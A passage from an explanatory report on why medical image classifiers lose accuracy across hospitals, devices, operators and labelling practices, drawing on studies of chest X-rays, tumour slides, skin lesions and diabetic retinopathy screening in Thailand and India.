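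A network can exploit a difference between hospitals only if it can tell their images apart. Researchers trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was wrong about only 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because many other parts of the image also revealed it. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

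Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia networks used this information by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the team varied the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
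| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The middle column is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the network did better on the ordinary test when the hospital was a better guide to the diagnosis. The evidence that this made the network perform worse at Indiana is weaker, because the 39 cases leave wide and overlapping margins of error (0.55–0.73 in the first row and 0.65–0.82 in the third). In the first table, the network trained on all the images from both sources had the highest AUC at Indiana, despite the sources' very unequal rates. That network also had many more images to learn from, which may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

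The problem can arise even within the hospital where a model was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments turned out to have machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%), so a model could predict it more accurately by recognising the machine. A model that did this would make errors if the emergency department later bought the same type of machine as the wards.

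### COVID-19 and the limits of an outside test

If a developer takes X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and X-rays of everyone else from another, the hospital predicts the label perfectly, which is more extreme than anything in the pneumonia experiment. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) concludes that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding features instead of signs of the disease. The detectors looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. The paper argues that the way developers had gathered the training images was nearly ideal for teaching a model shortcuts.

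DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on outside images does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drain. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" in the NIH collection therefore show a drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. Because other hospitals use drains too, its score there may stay high even though it misses patients who have not yet been treated.

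Researchers can instead look for shortcuts in the collection before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with models that each detect one suspicious property, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither, but the paper tested only these two properties, so other shortcuts could remain.

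*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The paper's examples of shortcuts are the patient's position and text printed on the image, both of which depend on the staff and the machine.

### Tumour slides from five hospitals

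In one of the ten tests in *WILDS*, a model classifies small patches of lymph node by whether they contain breast cancer that has spread. The roughly 456,000 patches come from slides at five hospitals. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not used in training. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a difference in prevalence cannot explain the drop. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staining is the main difference between hospitals in similar collections. None of the three special training methods they tried improved on ordinary training in this test.

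The 70.3% is an average over repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so two hospitals that followed the same training procedure could end up with noticeably different models. In the tests on blood cells and on slides from several scanners, later foundation models still responded to the source of the image as well as to the tissue.

The ten tests cannot show how often accuracy falls in general, because Koh and colleagues chose collections in which it did. They left out others, including a collection of driving scenes from different locations, because standard models performed well despite the change.

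The team also questions the usual way of calculating a gap, which is to compare a model's scores on images from two places. If a model scores 93% on one hospital's slides and 70% on another's, the second hospital's slides may simply be harder. The team instead keeps the test images fixed and changes the training images. In another of the ten tests, models find heads of wheat in overhead pictures of fields. A model trained on fields in some countries scored 49.6% on pictures from countries that were not in its training set. When the team replaced part of the training set with pictures from those new countries, the score on the same test was 63.3%. Dense wheat is hard to count anywhere, but both models were tested on the same pictures, so the shift itself must account for the 13.7-point difference.

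### Does laboratory accuracy predict field accuracy?

A clinic might still be able to use held-out accuracy to choose between models, even if the figure is too high. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large networks. For each pair of image collections, they plotted every model's accuracy on images like those it was trained on against its accuracy on images from the other collection.

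The points often fell close to a straight line. To make the line easier to see, the team converted each accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% became 0, 84% became 1 and 97.7% became 2. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.996 for a remake of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. For animals at new camera traps, it was 0.881 among networks pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

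Accuracy can differ between the laboratory and the field even when models' results fall on a line. Suppose the line passes through 0 and has a slope of 0.7. A model with 95% accuracy in the laboratory sits at 1.64 on the converted scale, which puts it at 1.15 in the field, or 87.5% accuracy. A model with 80% in the laboratory would have 72% in the field, and one with 99% would have 95%. Models keep the same ranking in the field, but finding the slope requires testing a few of them on labelled field images. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only sets a ceiling on field error and does not predict this linear pattern.

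Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model of the data. Each image is a long list of numbers, and the two classes form round clouds with centres on opposite sides of zero. In the field, the distance of the centres from zero is α times as large, the spread of the clouds is γ times as large, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any classifier that draws a straight boundary through zero,

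field accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × laboratory accuracy

with both accuracies on the converted scale. The random movement almost drops out because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one direction that the classifier measures. What remains is the same rescaling for every classifier, and so all the points fall on one line.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned, which isn't the case when they learned a shortcut. If every model relies on a metal token and the new hospital doesn't use tokens, the shift removes exactly that feature, and the models that rely on it most will lose the most accuracy.

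The tumour slides are the clearest exception in the study. Among models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the familiar-hospital figure was useless for choosing between them. Since some models reached 95% at the new hospital, its slides cannot be much harder in themselves, and difficulty cannot explain much of the accuracy gap reported in *WILDS*.

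Part of the scatter may arise because patches from one slide look alike, so half a million patches carry much less information than half a million independent pictures. Miller and colleagues imitated this similarity with everyday photographs by making many near-copies of a few pictures. The results scattered more, especially when the near-copies were in the test set.

The team created another exception by adding plain random noise to small photographs, which reduced R² to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The simplified model predicts this, because noise with that structure enlarges the clouds without changing their shape.

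In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data, combined with many features that are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make models with higher laboratory accuracy do worse in the field. For example, a network might fit mislabelled training images by memorising irrelevant details, which then mislead it when they change. Large medical collections are at some risk because a program often takes their labels from written reports. When Zech and colleagues checked the program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays against labels assigned by hand, it found 34 of 41 pneumonia cases.

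A high R² is also less informative about models with similar accuracy. The lines are fitted to models ranging from very poor to excellent, but a clinic would only consider the best ones. The ranking of those can change between the laboratory and the field, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network and for the blood-cell models. Laboratory accuracy is a reasonable way to discard bad models, but choosing among good ones requires images from the clinic.

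In tests by Miller and colleagues, pre-training on other data raised accuracy in both the laboratory and the field. On satellite pictures, it moved the models further up the same line relating laboratory accuracy to field accuracy, so their field accuracy was about what their laboratory accuracy predicted. On camera-trap pictures, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. The team suggests that everyday photographs show objects from many angles and may prepare a network for a camera in an unfamiliar position, whereas satellites always look straight down. If that is right, a foundation model will narrow the gap between laboratory and field accuracy when its training images include the kind of variation found in the field. The networks tested are older and smaller than current foundation models, which may behave differently.

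### Several causes at once

The Mount Sinai pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 when it was tested on X-rays from the NIH. Differences in X-ray machines may have caused the drop, but the three sources of X-rays also differed in at least four other ways.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays labelled pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Patients' mean age | 63 | 47 | 50 |
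| Setting | Mostly inpatients, portable machines | Mix not reported | Outpatients |
| How the labels were made | Program trained on 405 reports | Program with hand-written rules | People who read the reports |

Some of these differences depend on each other. Inpatients are often too ill to walk to the X-ray department, so staff bring a portable machine to the bed. The type of machine, the severity of the illness and the age of the patient therefore change together, and no statistical test on the results can fully separate their effects. The labels also mean different things at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. Part of the high rate there is probably annotation shift, because the same image might have counted as negative at the NIH.

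Comparing networks on the same test images, as Koh and colleagues advise, can help show how much of a fall in performance comes from training elsewhere. On the NIH's images, the network trained there had an AUC of 0.750 and the one trained at Mount Sinai had 0.717, a difference of 0.033. The Mount Sinai network's AUC had fallen by 0.085 in total, so the other 0.052 may only mean that NIH images or labels were harder to predict. The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai, but it was 0.107 lower there than that of the network trained on Mount Sinai's own images. The usual before-and-after comparison therefore overstated one loss and understated the other. The calculation is rough, because the NIH supplied more than twice as many X-rays for training. It also doesn't identify the cause, since a network trained at the test site has adapted to the machines, patients and labels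 there.

A classifier's performance can fall even when the images come from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which covered February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which covered March 2020 to January 2022. Had the sets come from two hospitals, someone might well have attributed the fall to the change of hospital. Here the possible causes include changes in the disease and its treatment, and chance in how the first set was divided. The team examined the role of chance by redividing the training set 200 times.

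To separate the effect of the X-ray machine from that of the hospital, researchers need images in which the two do not always change together. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, used COVID-19 X-rays from two centres and several models of X-ray device. If both centres own the same device, researchers can compare the centres while holding the hardware constant. They can also compare two devices within one centre, which keeps most other things the same. A hospital investigating a fall in performance can do the same with its own records if it stored the name of the device with each image.

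Differences in labelling can also hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is truly right about 95% of patients at its home hospital, but 10% of the labels there are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy will be 86%, because its answers differ from nearly all the wrong labels. At a second hospital the model is right about only 88% of patients, but specialists have checked every label, so its measured accuracy is also 88%. Measured accuracy rises by two points between the hospitals, although the share of patients the model gets wrong more than doubles, from 5% to 12%.

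## Studies of the people who take and label the images

Careless photography can reduce a classifier's accuracy. The photographer's effect is easiest to measure by counting unusable pictures. Temple University in Philadelphia runs one eye-screening programme in both primary care offices and ophthalmology clinics. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, a news report of a 2024 conference talk, 42.5% of the photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two ophthalmology clinics. Medical assistants took the primary care pictures, some of which showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall, while the clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging.

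All the operators had been trained on the camera, but Madelyn Class, the medical student who led the study, suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. In the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *The Temple Health Experience*, the programme's staff advise each office to train two or three assistants, so that each takes enough pictures to keep up the skill. Offices often did better when they booked camera appointments like doctor's appointments, provided that staff took photographs at least weekly.

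The patients differed as well as the operators. In the ophthalmology clinics, 24% of patients had retinopathy beyond the mild stage, against 13% in primary care. This probably doesn't explain the gap in picture quality, because severe disease made patients harder to photograph at Karlsburg, yet the clinics with the sicker patients had the better pictures. The bad pictures may explain part of the difference in disease. If the two percentages include patients whose pictures were ungradable, the rates among patients with gradable pictures are roughly 28% and 23%. Pupil size is a more serious problem for the comparison, because wider pupils could explain much of the gap in picture quality. Ophthalmology clinics can easily give dilating drops, but neither account mentions them.

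### Three operators in one hospital

The Karlsburg study of IDx-DR compared operators within one hospital, where nobody used drops. The table gives Hunfeld and colleagues' results for the three operators who examined more than a few patients.

| Operator | Patients | No picture obtained | Picture rejected by the software | Without a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | 474 | 15.8% | 26.4% | 42% |
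| Nurse 2 | 212 | 3.3% | 23.6% | 27% |
| Medical student | 86 | 0% | 29.1% | 29% |

The student was a beginner but got results from a larger share of patients than nurse 1 did. The difference between the two nurses is too large to be due to chance. Nurse 1 may have had older patients or used the less successful Zeiss camera more often, but the camera alone cannot explain the difference. Staff got no picture from about 19 of the 47 patients they tried to photograph with the Zeiss. Even if nurse 1 had seen all 47, about 13% of this nurse's other patients would still have had no picture.

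The student also became faster with practice. A full set of four pictures took 219 seconds per patient on the first day, 137 seconds later, and 165 seconds after the 196-day break.

Beginners can get usable pictures almost as often as specialists if they can use drops to widen small pupils. Tran and colleagues describe a study in which most of the primary care operators had never photographed an eye before. They got usable pictures from 90% of patients at the first attempt and 97% when they could give drops to those who needed them, compared with 98% at eye-care sites. Sensitivity and specificity were about the same in both settings. Because drops fixed most of the primary care failures without a change of operator, a clinic with many unusable pictures should check for small pupils before it looks for faults in its operators' work.

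### Who decides that a picture is unusable

Readers differ in how often they judge an image ungradable. In one urban screening programme, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. The optometrist and the general ophthalmologist rejected more images than the retina specialist. Two clinics with equally good photographers could therefore report very different failure rates.

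The failure rate of photography also depends on whether a failure means that both of a patient's eyes were ungradable or that at least one was, and either definition is reasonable. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* covers 2,756 patients photographed in primary care between 2017 and 2019. Specialists could grade neither eye in 15.6% of patients, while 29.6% had at least one ungradable eye.

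Software may be no better at judging image quality. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) had the staff of ten Danish general practices photograph their own patients. The staff darkened the room and were supposed to retake any picture that the software rated insufficient, but it rated none that way. Two specialists in image quality later classed 18.6% of the pictures as ungradable. That figure includes the 10.8% on which they disagreed, so only about 8% looked ungradable to both.

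The software's sensitivity was 73.7% on all the pictures (14 of 19 diseased images) and 80.0% after the team removed the ungradable ones (12 of 15). With so few diseased images, the study can't show how much bad pictures reduced sensitivity. It is much better evidence that staff were working without a usable quality check. The quality check in another system, in India, was nearly as permissive. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the AI accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes, while human graders rejected 50 (7.3%), 21 of which had cataracts.

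### Ink on the skin

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured how these markings affect a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas and 107 benign, without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink.

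| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged (of 23) | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Benign moles flagged (of 107) | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same, the ink must have caused the 41 extra false alarms. The team suspects that ink was more common on melanomas than on benign moles in the training pictures, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. The classifier did better on cropped pictures than on uncropped ones without ink, which suggests that something else around the moles had also caused errors, or that the classifier works better when the mole fills the frame. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

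AUC fell much less than specificity because the ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas. A clinic that marks every mole could recover some of the lost specificity by raising its threshold. This won't work if one doctor marks moles and another doesn't, since a threshold high enough for the marked moles may miss melanomas among the unmarked ones. A change of staff could then change the error rate even with the same camera and patients.

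Scale bars, the small rulers that some systems print on the picture, can be just as harmful. Winkler, Sies and colleagues later tested several designs. Four cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, and two reduced AUC significantly. Sensitivity hardly changed.

Whether ink becomes a shortcut depends on which lesions are in the training set. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept pictures with ink markings because every lesion was a melanoma that needed removal, so a model could not use the ink to tell melanomas from benign moles. The paper still mentions a risk that doctors outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often, in which case a model could use the ink to guess thickness.

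### Thirteen graders in Thailand

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed comparison of graders in a working programme. It used 25,326 gradable photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Each of 13 regions supplied one grader, who was an ophthalmologist, a nurse or a technician. All had at least two years' experience and received a tutorial, the same written protocol and the same grading software.

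The graders' overall sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 73%, ranging from 41% in one region to 91% in another. Google's algorithm reached 97%. Specificity was 98% for the graders and 96% for the algorithm. The reference standard inflated both sensitivity figures, and the team estimates that a full review of every image would have lowered them to 61% for the graders and 86% for the algorithm.

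Each grader saw only the pictures from one region, so some may have had harder cases. But the algorithm's sensitivity on the same regional sets stayed between 89% and 99%, which suggests that most of the spread came from the graders.

These differences matter to anyone who trains a model on local grades. In the region with 41% sensitivity, 59 of every 100 diseased photographs would enter the training set with the label "healthy". Suppose first that the grader's misses are random and that 2% of healthy photographs get the label "diseased". If p is the true probability of disease for a photograph, a model that fits these labels perfectly will give it this score:

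score = 0.41 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

If a grader misses diseased cases at random, a model trained on those labels might score a photograph that certainly shows disease at only 0.41. With the threshold at 0.5, the model then flags nobody. The ranking is still correct, so lowering the threshold to about 0.2 fixes the problem. But real misses are unlikely to be random. If the grader overlooks faint signs, the model learns to classify faint signs as healthy, and changing the threshold will not correct that.

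Local grades also distort the score of a model trained elsewhere. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the grader with 41% sensitivity and 98% specificity labels 59 patients as diseased, of whom 41 really are. A perfect model flags all 100 diseased patients, but these include only 41 of the grader's 59, so its measured sensitivity is 69%. In the region where the grader catches 91% of cases, the same calculation gives 83%. A hospital group that compared the two sites would see a 14-point drop in measured sensitivity, even though the model made no mistakes at either site.

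### How much graders disagree

Percentage agreement makes graders look more consistent than they are. Two Danish ophthalmologists in the study by Krogh and colleagues gave the same grade to 92.8% of images. Most of the images showed no disease, though, so two graders who mostly answered "no disease" would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

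A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Danish pair's kappa was 0.52, which implies that they would agree about 85% of the time by chance. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, found a kappa of 0.69 between a grader in the field and one working remotely.

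Agreement between human graders helps put a model's errors in proportion. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* applied an algorithm developed on photographs of dilated pupils to community screening done without dilating drops. The algorithm's kappa with the final grades was 0.47 for disease that needed referral. Smaller pupils may explain part of this low agreement, but the programme's own first and second graders had a kappa of only 0.60 with each other. The second graders agreed much better with the final grades (0.84), but unlike the algorithm, they had helped to set those grades.

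### Discussing the case until everyone agrees

One way to resolve disagreement is adjudication, in which several experts grade alone and then discuss each disputed image until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists do this for 1,958 photographs. Each specialist working alone had caught only 74–82% of the moderate or worse retinopathy identified by the agreed grades, with almost no false alarms. A majority vote of the three caught 88%, and the specialists identified the other 12% of cases only through discussion.

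Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the agreed grade. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are the earliest sign of the disease, accounted for 36% of these cases. Another 16% were disagreements over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. A further 20% came from artefacts, often a lens flaw or speck of dust that looked like a lesion in many pictures. A dirty camera can therefore cause errors in the labels as well as the images, and a model trained on both may learn to classify dust as a sign of disease.

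Poor labels can also hide changes in a model's performance. When Krause and colleagues gave their network sharper images, its AUC for mild or worse retinopathy rose by only about 1% measured against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the agreed grades. Noisy grades could presumably also keep a clinic from noticing that its model has deteriorated.

The specialists who adjudicated the grades said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice. A model scored against adjudicated grades in the laboratory and everyday grades in the clinic may therefore seem to get worse even if only the grading has changed.

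### When the definition changes

In the same study, the specialists found that they had been using two definitions of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Its visible sign is hard exudates, which are yellowish fatty deposits. Under the protocol, exudates counted if they were within one disc diameter of the centre. A disc diameter is the width of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Some specialists had counted exudates up to two disc diameters away. The team reassessed the images under the one-disc rule and dropped the specialists' independent grades for macular oedema from the analysis.

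Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients moves from the first rule to the second, which is stricter about which eyes count as healthy. Of these patients, 40 have exudates only between one and two disc diameters from the centre. The classifier, trained under the first rule, flags 8 of these 40.

| | One-disc rule | Two-disc rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who count as diseased | 60 | 100 |
| Diseased and flagged | 54 | 62 |
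| Diseased and missed | 6 | 38 |
| Healthy but flagged | 47 | 39 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 62% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96% |

The classifier flags the same 101 people before and after the change, which is purely annotation shift. A monthly report would still show sensitivity falling by 28 points, and staff might reasonably suspect a camera fault. A change in the other direction, from two discs to one, would look like a sudden improvement.

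To find the cause, the clinic can have its graders relabel photographs taken before the change. If the model's sensitivity drops on these photographs too, the graders have changed. The drop is still harmful if the clinic adopted the wider rule because those 40 patients need treatment, since the model now misses 32 people it should find.

### When the label depends on the AI

After a hospital installs a classifier, the people who label its images can usually see the classifier's answer. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the classifier flags 80 of them. A doctor who labels the images without seeing its answers finds 90 of the patients, including 75 that the classifier flagged and 15 that it missed. Based on this doctor's labels, the classifier's sensitivity is 75 out of 90, or 83%, which is close to the true 80%.

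Now the doctor sees the AI's answer first. The doctor accepts all 80 flags, including 5 cases the doctor would otherwise have missed, but trusts the AI's "healthy" results too readily and finds only 5 of the 20 cases it missed. The labels now contain 85 diseased patients, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%, even though the AI is no better than before. If developers retrain it on these labels, the 15 patients missed by both will enter the training set as healthy, which reinforces the AI's existing errors.

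In the Thai study, the reference standard also depended on the algorithm, but because of the scoring rule rather than graders copying its output. Specialists reviewed the cases in which the algorithm and the regional grader disagreed about referable disease. Where the two agreed, their shared grade normally became the reference standard, so a patient whom both had missed counted as healthy. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had specialists check about 5% of the agreed cases, and the specialists confirmed 96.2% of the grades for moderate or worse retinopathy.

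When most patients are healthy, a few diseased patients missed by both the algorithm and the grader are enough to distort sensitivity. Suppose 112 of 1,000 patients are diseased, and the algorithm finds 97 of them and the grader 73, while both miss the same 12. The scoring rule counts only the other 100 as diseased, so the algorithm appears to catch 97% when it catches 87%. In the actual study, the correction lowered the algorithm's sensitivity from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%.

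Researchers can prevent this by hiding the AI's output from the graders. The Danish team of Krogh and colleagues did so, as did the Liberian study *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* and the Italian study *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*. Their reference standards still differ. The Italian study used one ophthalmologist, and the Liberian study used two optometrists, with a retina specialist to settle disputes. The Danish team used two ophthalmologists and excluded the roughly 5% of images on which the two disagreed about whether disease was present. Those were probably the hardest images, so excluding them may have improved the AI's score.

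In routine care, staff can usually see the AI's result. At Temple, they enter the software's retinopathy result in the patient's record. An optometrist checks some of the pictures for other eye diseases, and the programme books an eye examination for patients with a positive or ungradable result. If a developer later used these records as training labels, many of the "no retinopathy" labels would be copies of the software's output. The developer could not measure the software's sensitivity from the records either, because patients it wrongly cleared would have no examination showing the error. Even among patients who needed a follow-up, only 58% in primary care and 80% in ophthalmology had one.

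### Why human drift is hard to measure

Human drift is probably the least measured of the three kinds. An experimenter can compare phones by fixing them to a mount and photographing the same pictures with each. Operators are harder to compare because they get better with practice and worse without it, and may take more care when they know someone is counting their failures. The first operator's flash also narrows the patient's pupil before a second operator can try.

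Missing records are another obstacle to studying the people who take and label images. A camera can automatically write its model name into every image file, which lets the Mayo Clinic's monitoring raise an alert when a new scanner appears. The name of the person who took or graded the picture is recorded only if the hospital chose to store it. Failed pictures, such as those of eyelids or curtains, also seldom reach research collections.

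Checking graders' accuracy is expensive because it requires more skilled graders. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated labels for 3,737 development images, but not for the more than 1.6 million training images. The Thai team could check only a small part of the cases on which the algorithm and the grader agreed.

In a fair test of operators, two people would photograph the same patients with the same camera, in random order and with a pause for the pupils to recover. None of the operator comparisons from Temple or Karlsburg did this. Graders are easier to test because a photograph does not change between readings. Every few months, a clinic could add the same 50 old photographs to the queue without telling the graders, and compare the new grades with the old ones.

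## Eye screening: AI in clinics in Thailand and India

In a clinic, the camera, the room and the operator all affect the photograph. Researchers have studied Google's classifier for diabetic retinopathy both in the laboratory and in clinics. Google trained the system, now called ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), on more than 130,000 photographs from an American screening programme and Indian hospitals. It is the algorithm that outperformed the 13 regional graders in Thailand.

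*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares its results with earlier ones. In the table, "sight-threatening" means severe retinopathy, proliferative retinopathy (in which fragile new blood vessels grow) or macular oedema.

| Photographs | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US archive (2016) | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
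| French archive (2016) | Referable | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Two Indian sites, two versions of the model (2019) | Moderate or worse | 89–93% | 92–98% |
| Thai clinics (2022) | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Indian clinics (2025) | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The studies count different grades of disease, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. Accuracy did not collapse as it did on leaf photographs from the internet. But the last row excludes every image the system rejected, and rejections caused much of the trouble in the clinics.

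### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes at check-ups and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses usually emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the answers. Google's software could, in principle, give an answer in under ten minutes. Most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. They hoped to learn from the software and to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

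Over eight months, the team repeatedly visited 11 clinics in two provinces to observe and interview the nurses. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When a patient's eyes are undilated, a room that is too bright can also be a problem. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that lighting differed between clinics and that some pictures had blurs or dark areas. Environmental and human drift probably both contributed to the rejections, but neither account gives the number due to each.

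If the system rejected a patient's picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off or had no car. Nurses found this especially frustrating when the eye in the picture looked healthy to them. Some retook the picture, and some edited the file to get it accepted, though editing might get a dark picture past the check without adding any detail.

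Slow internet connections also slowed screening, because every picture had to be uploaded to remote computers for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. No accuracy test would reveal these delays, but they add time to each retake.

During the study, the team changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed images the software had refused, alongside the patient's medical records, and decided whether the patient needed to travel. This spared some patients a journey but did not lower the refusal rate, and it used specialists' time that the software was supposed to save. Google's own staff did this research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

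### Accuracy in the Thai programme

The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's accuracy, probably *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). Nine primary care sites used the system on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Judged against the agreed grades of a specialist panel, the system was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of patients and the regional specialists in 93.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The system detected 91.4% of cases and the regional specialists 84.8%, with nearly the same specificity.

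The confidence interval for the 94.7% figure is 93.0% to 96.2%. An interval based on all 7,651 patients should be about a third as wide, so the panel probably graded only a sample of them.

The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%). This total combines retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people had to travel because of a bad picture. Retinal Physician says that the system rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study, presumably depending on the clinic. If so, the overall accuracy figure combines clinics with very different rejection rates. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, but it excluded only 289 people in total, so this cannot have hidden many failures.

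Yuan and Lee, in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), point out that the programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. If those graders checked the system's results in routine care, specificity might be lower than in the study. They also call the expected benefits, such as more patients attending their referrals, "implied but unproven".

### The audit in India

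Aravind Eye Hospitals, a hospital group in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 patients. Staff try up to three times to photograph each eye without pupil-widening drops. If every picture is ungradable, they use the drops and try again. To check the system in use, Brant and colleagues drew random images about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, and had three American ophthalmologists grade each one. The final sample was 4,537 images, one per patient, from 45 sites.

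| | System | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable for retinopathy | 947 (20.9%) | 596 (13.1%) |
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 257 | 146 |
| Sight-threatening disease | 489 | 398 |

On gradable images, the system's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. About half of the images it classed as severe or proliferative showed milder disease or none. Brant and colleagues say the threshold favours sensitivity, and a false alarm harms a patient much less than a missed case.

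The system refused 351 more images than the experts did, so at least 351 of its 947 refusals were pictures that an expert could read. It refused 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect that cataracts and pupils that did not widen fully caused this difference, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to confirm it. A third of the patients in the audit were over 60. At these rates, the system would refuse about 25% of images at a clinic with the same equipment and equally skilled staff, but with 60% of its patients over 60.

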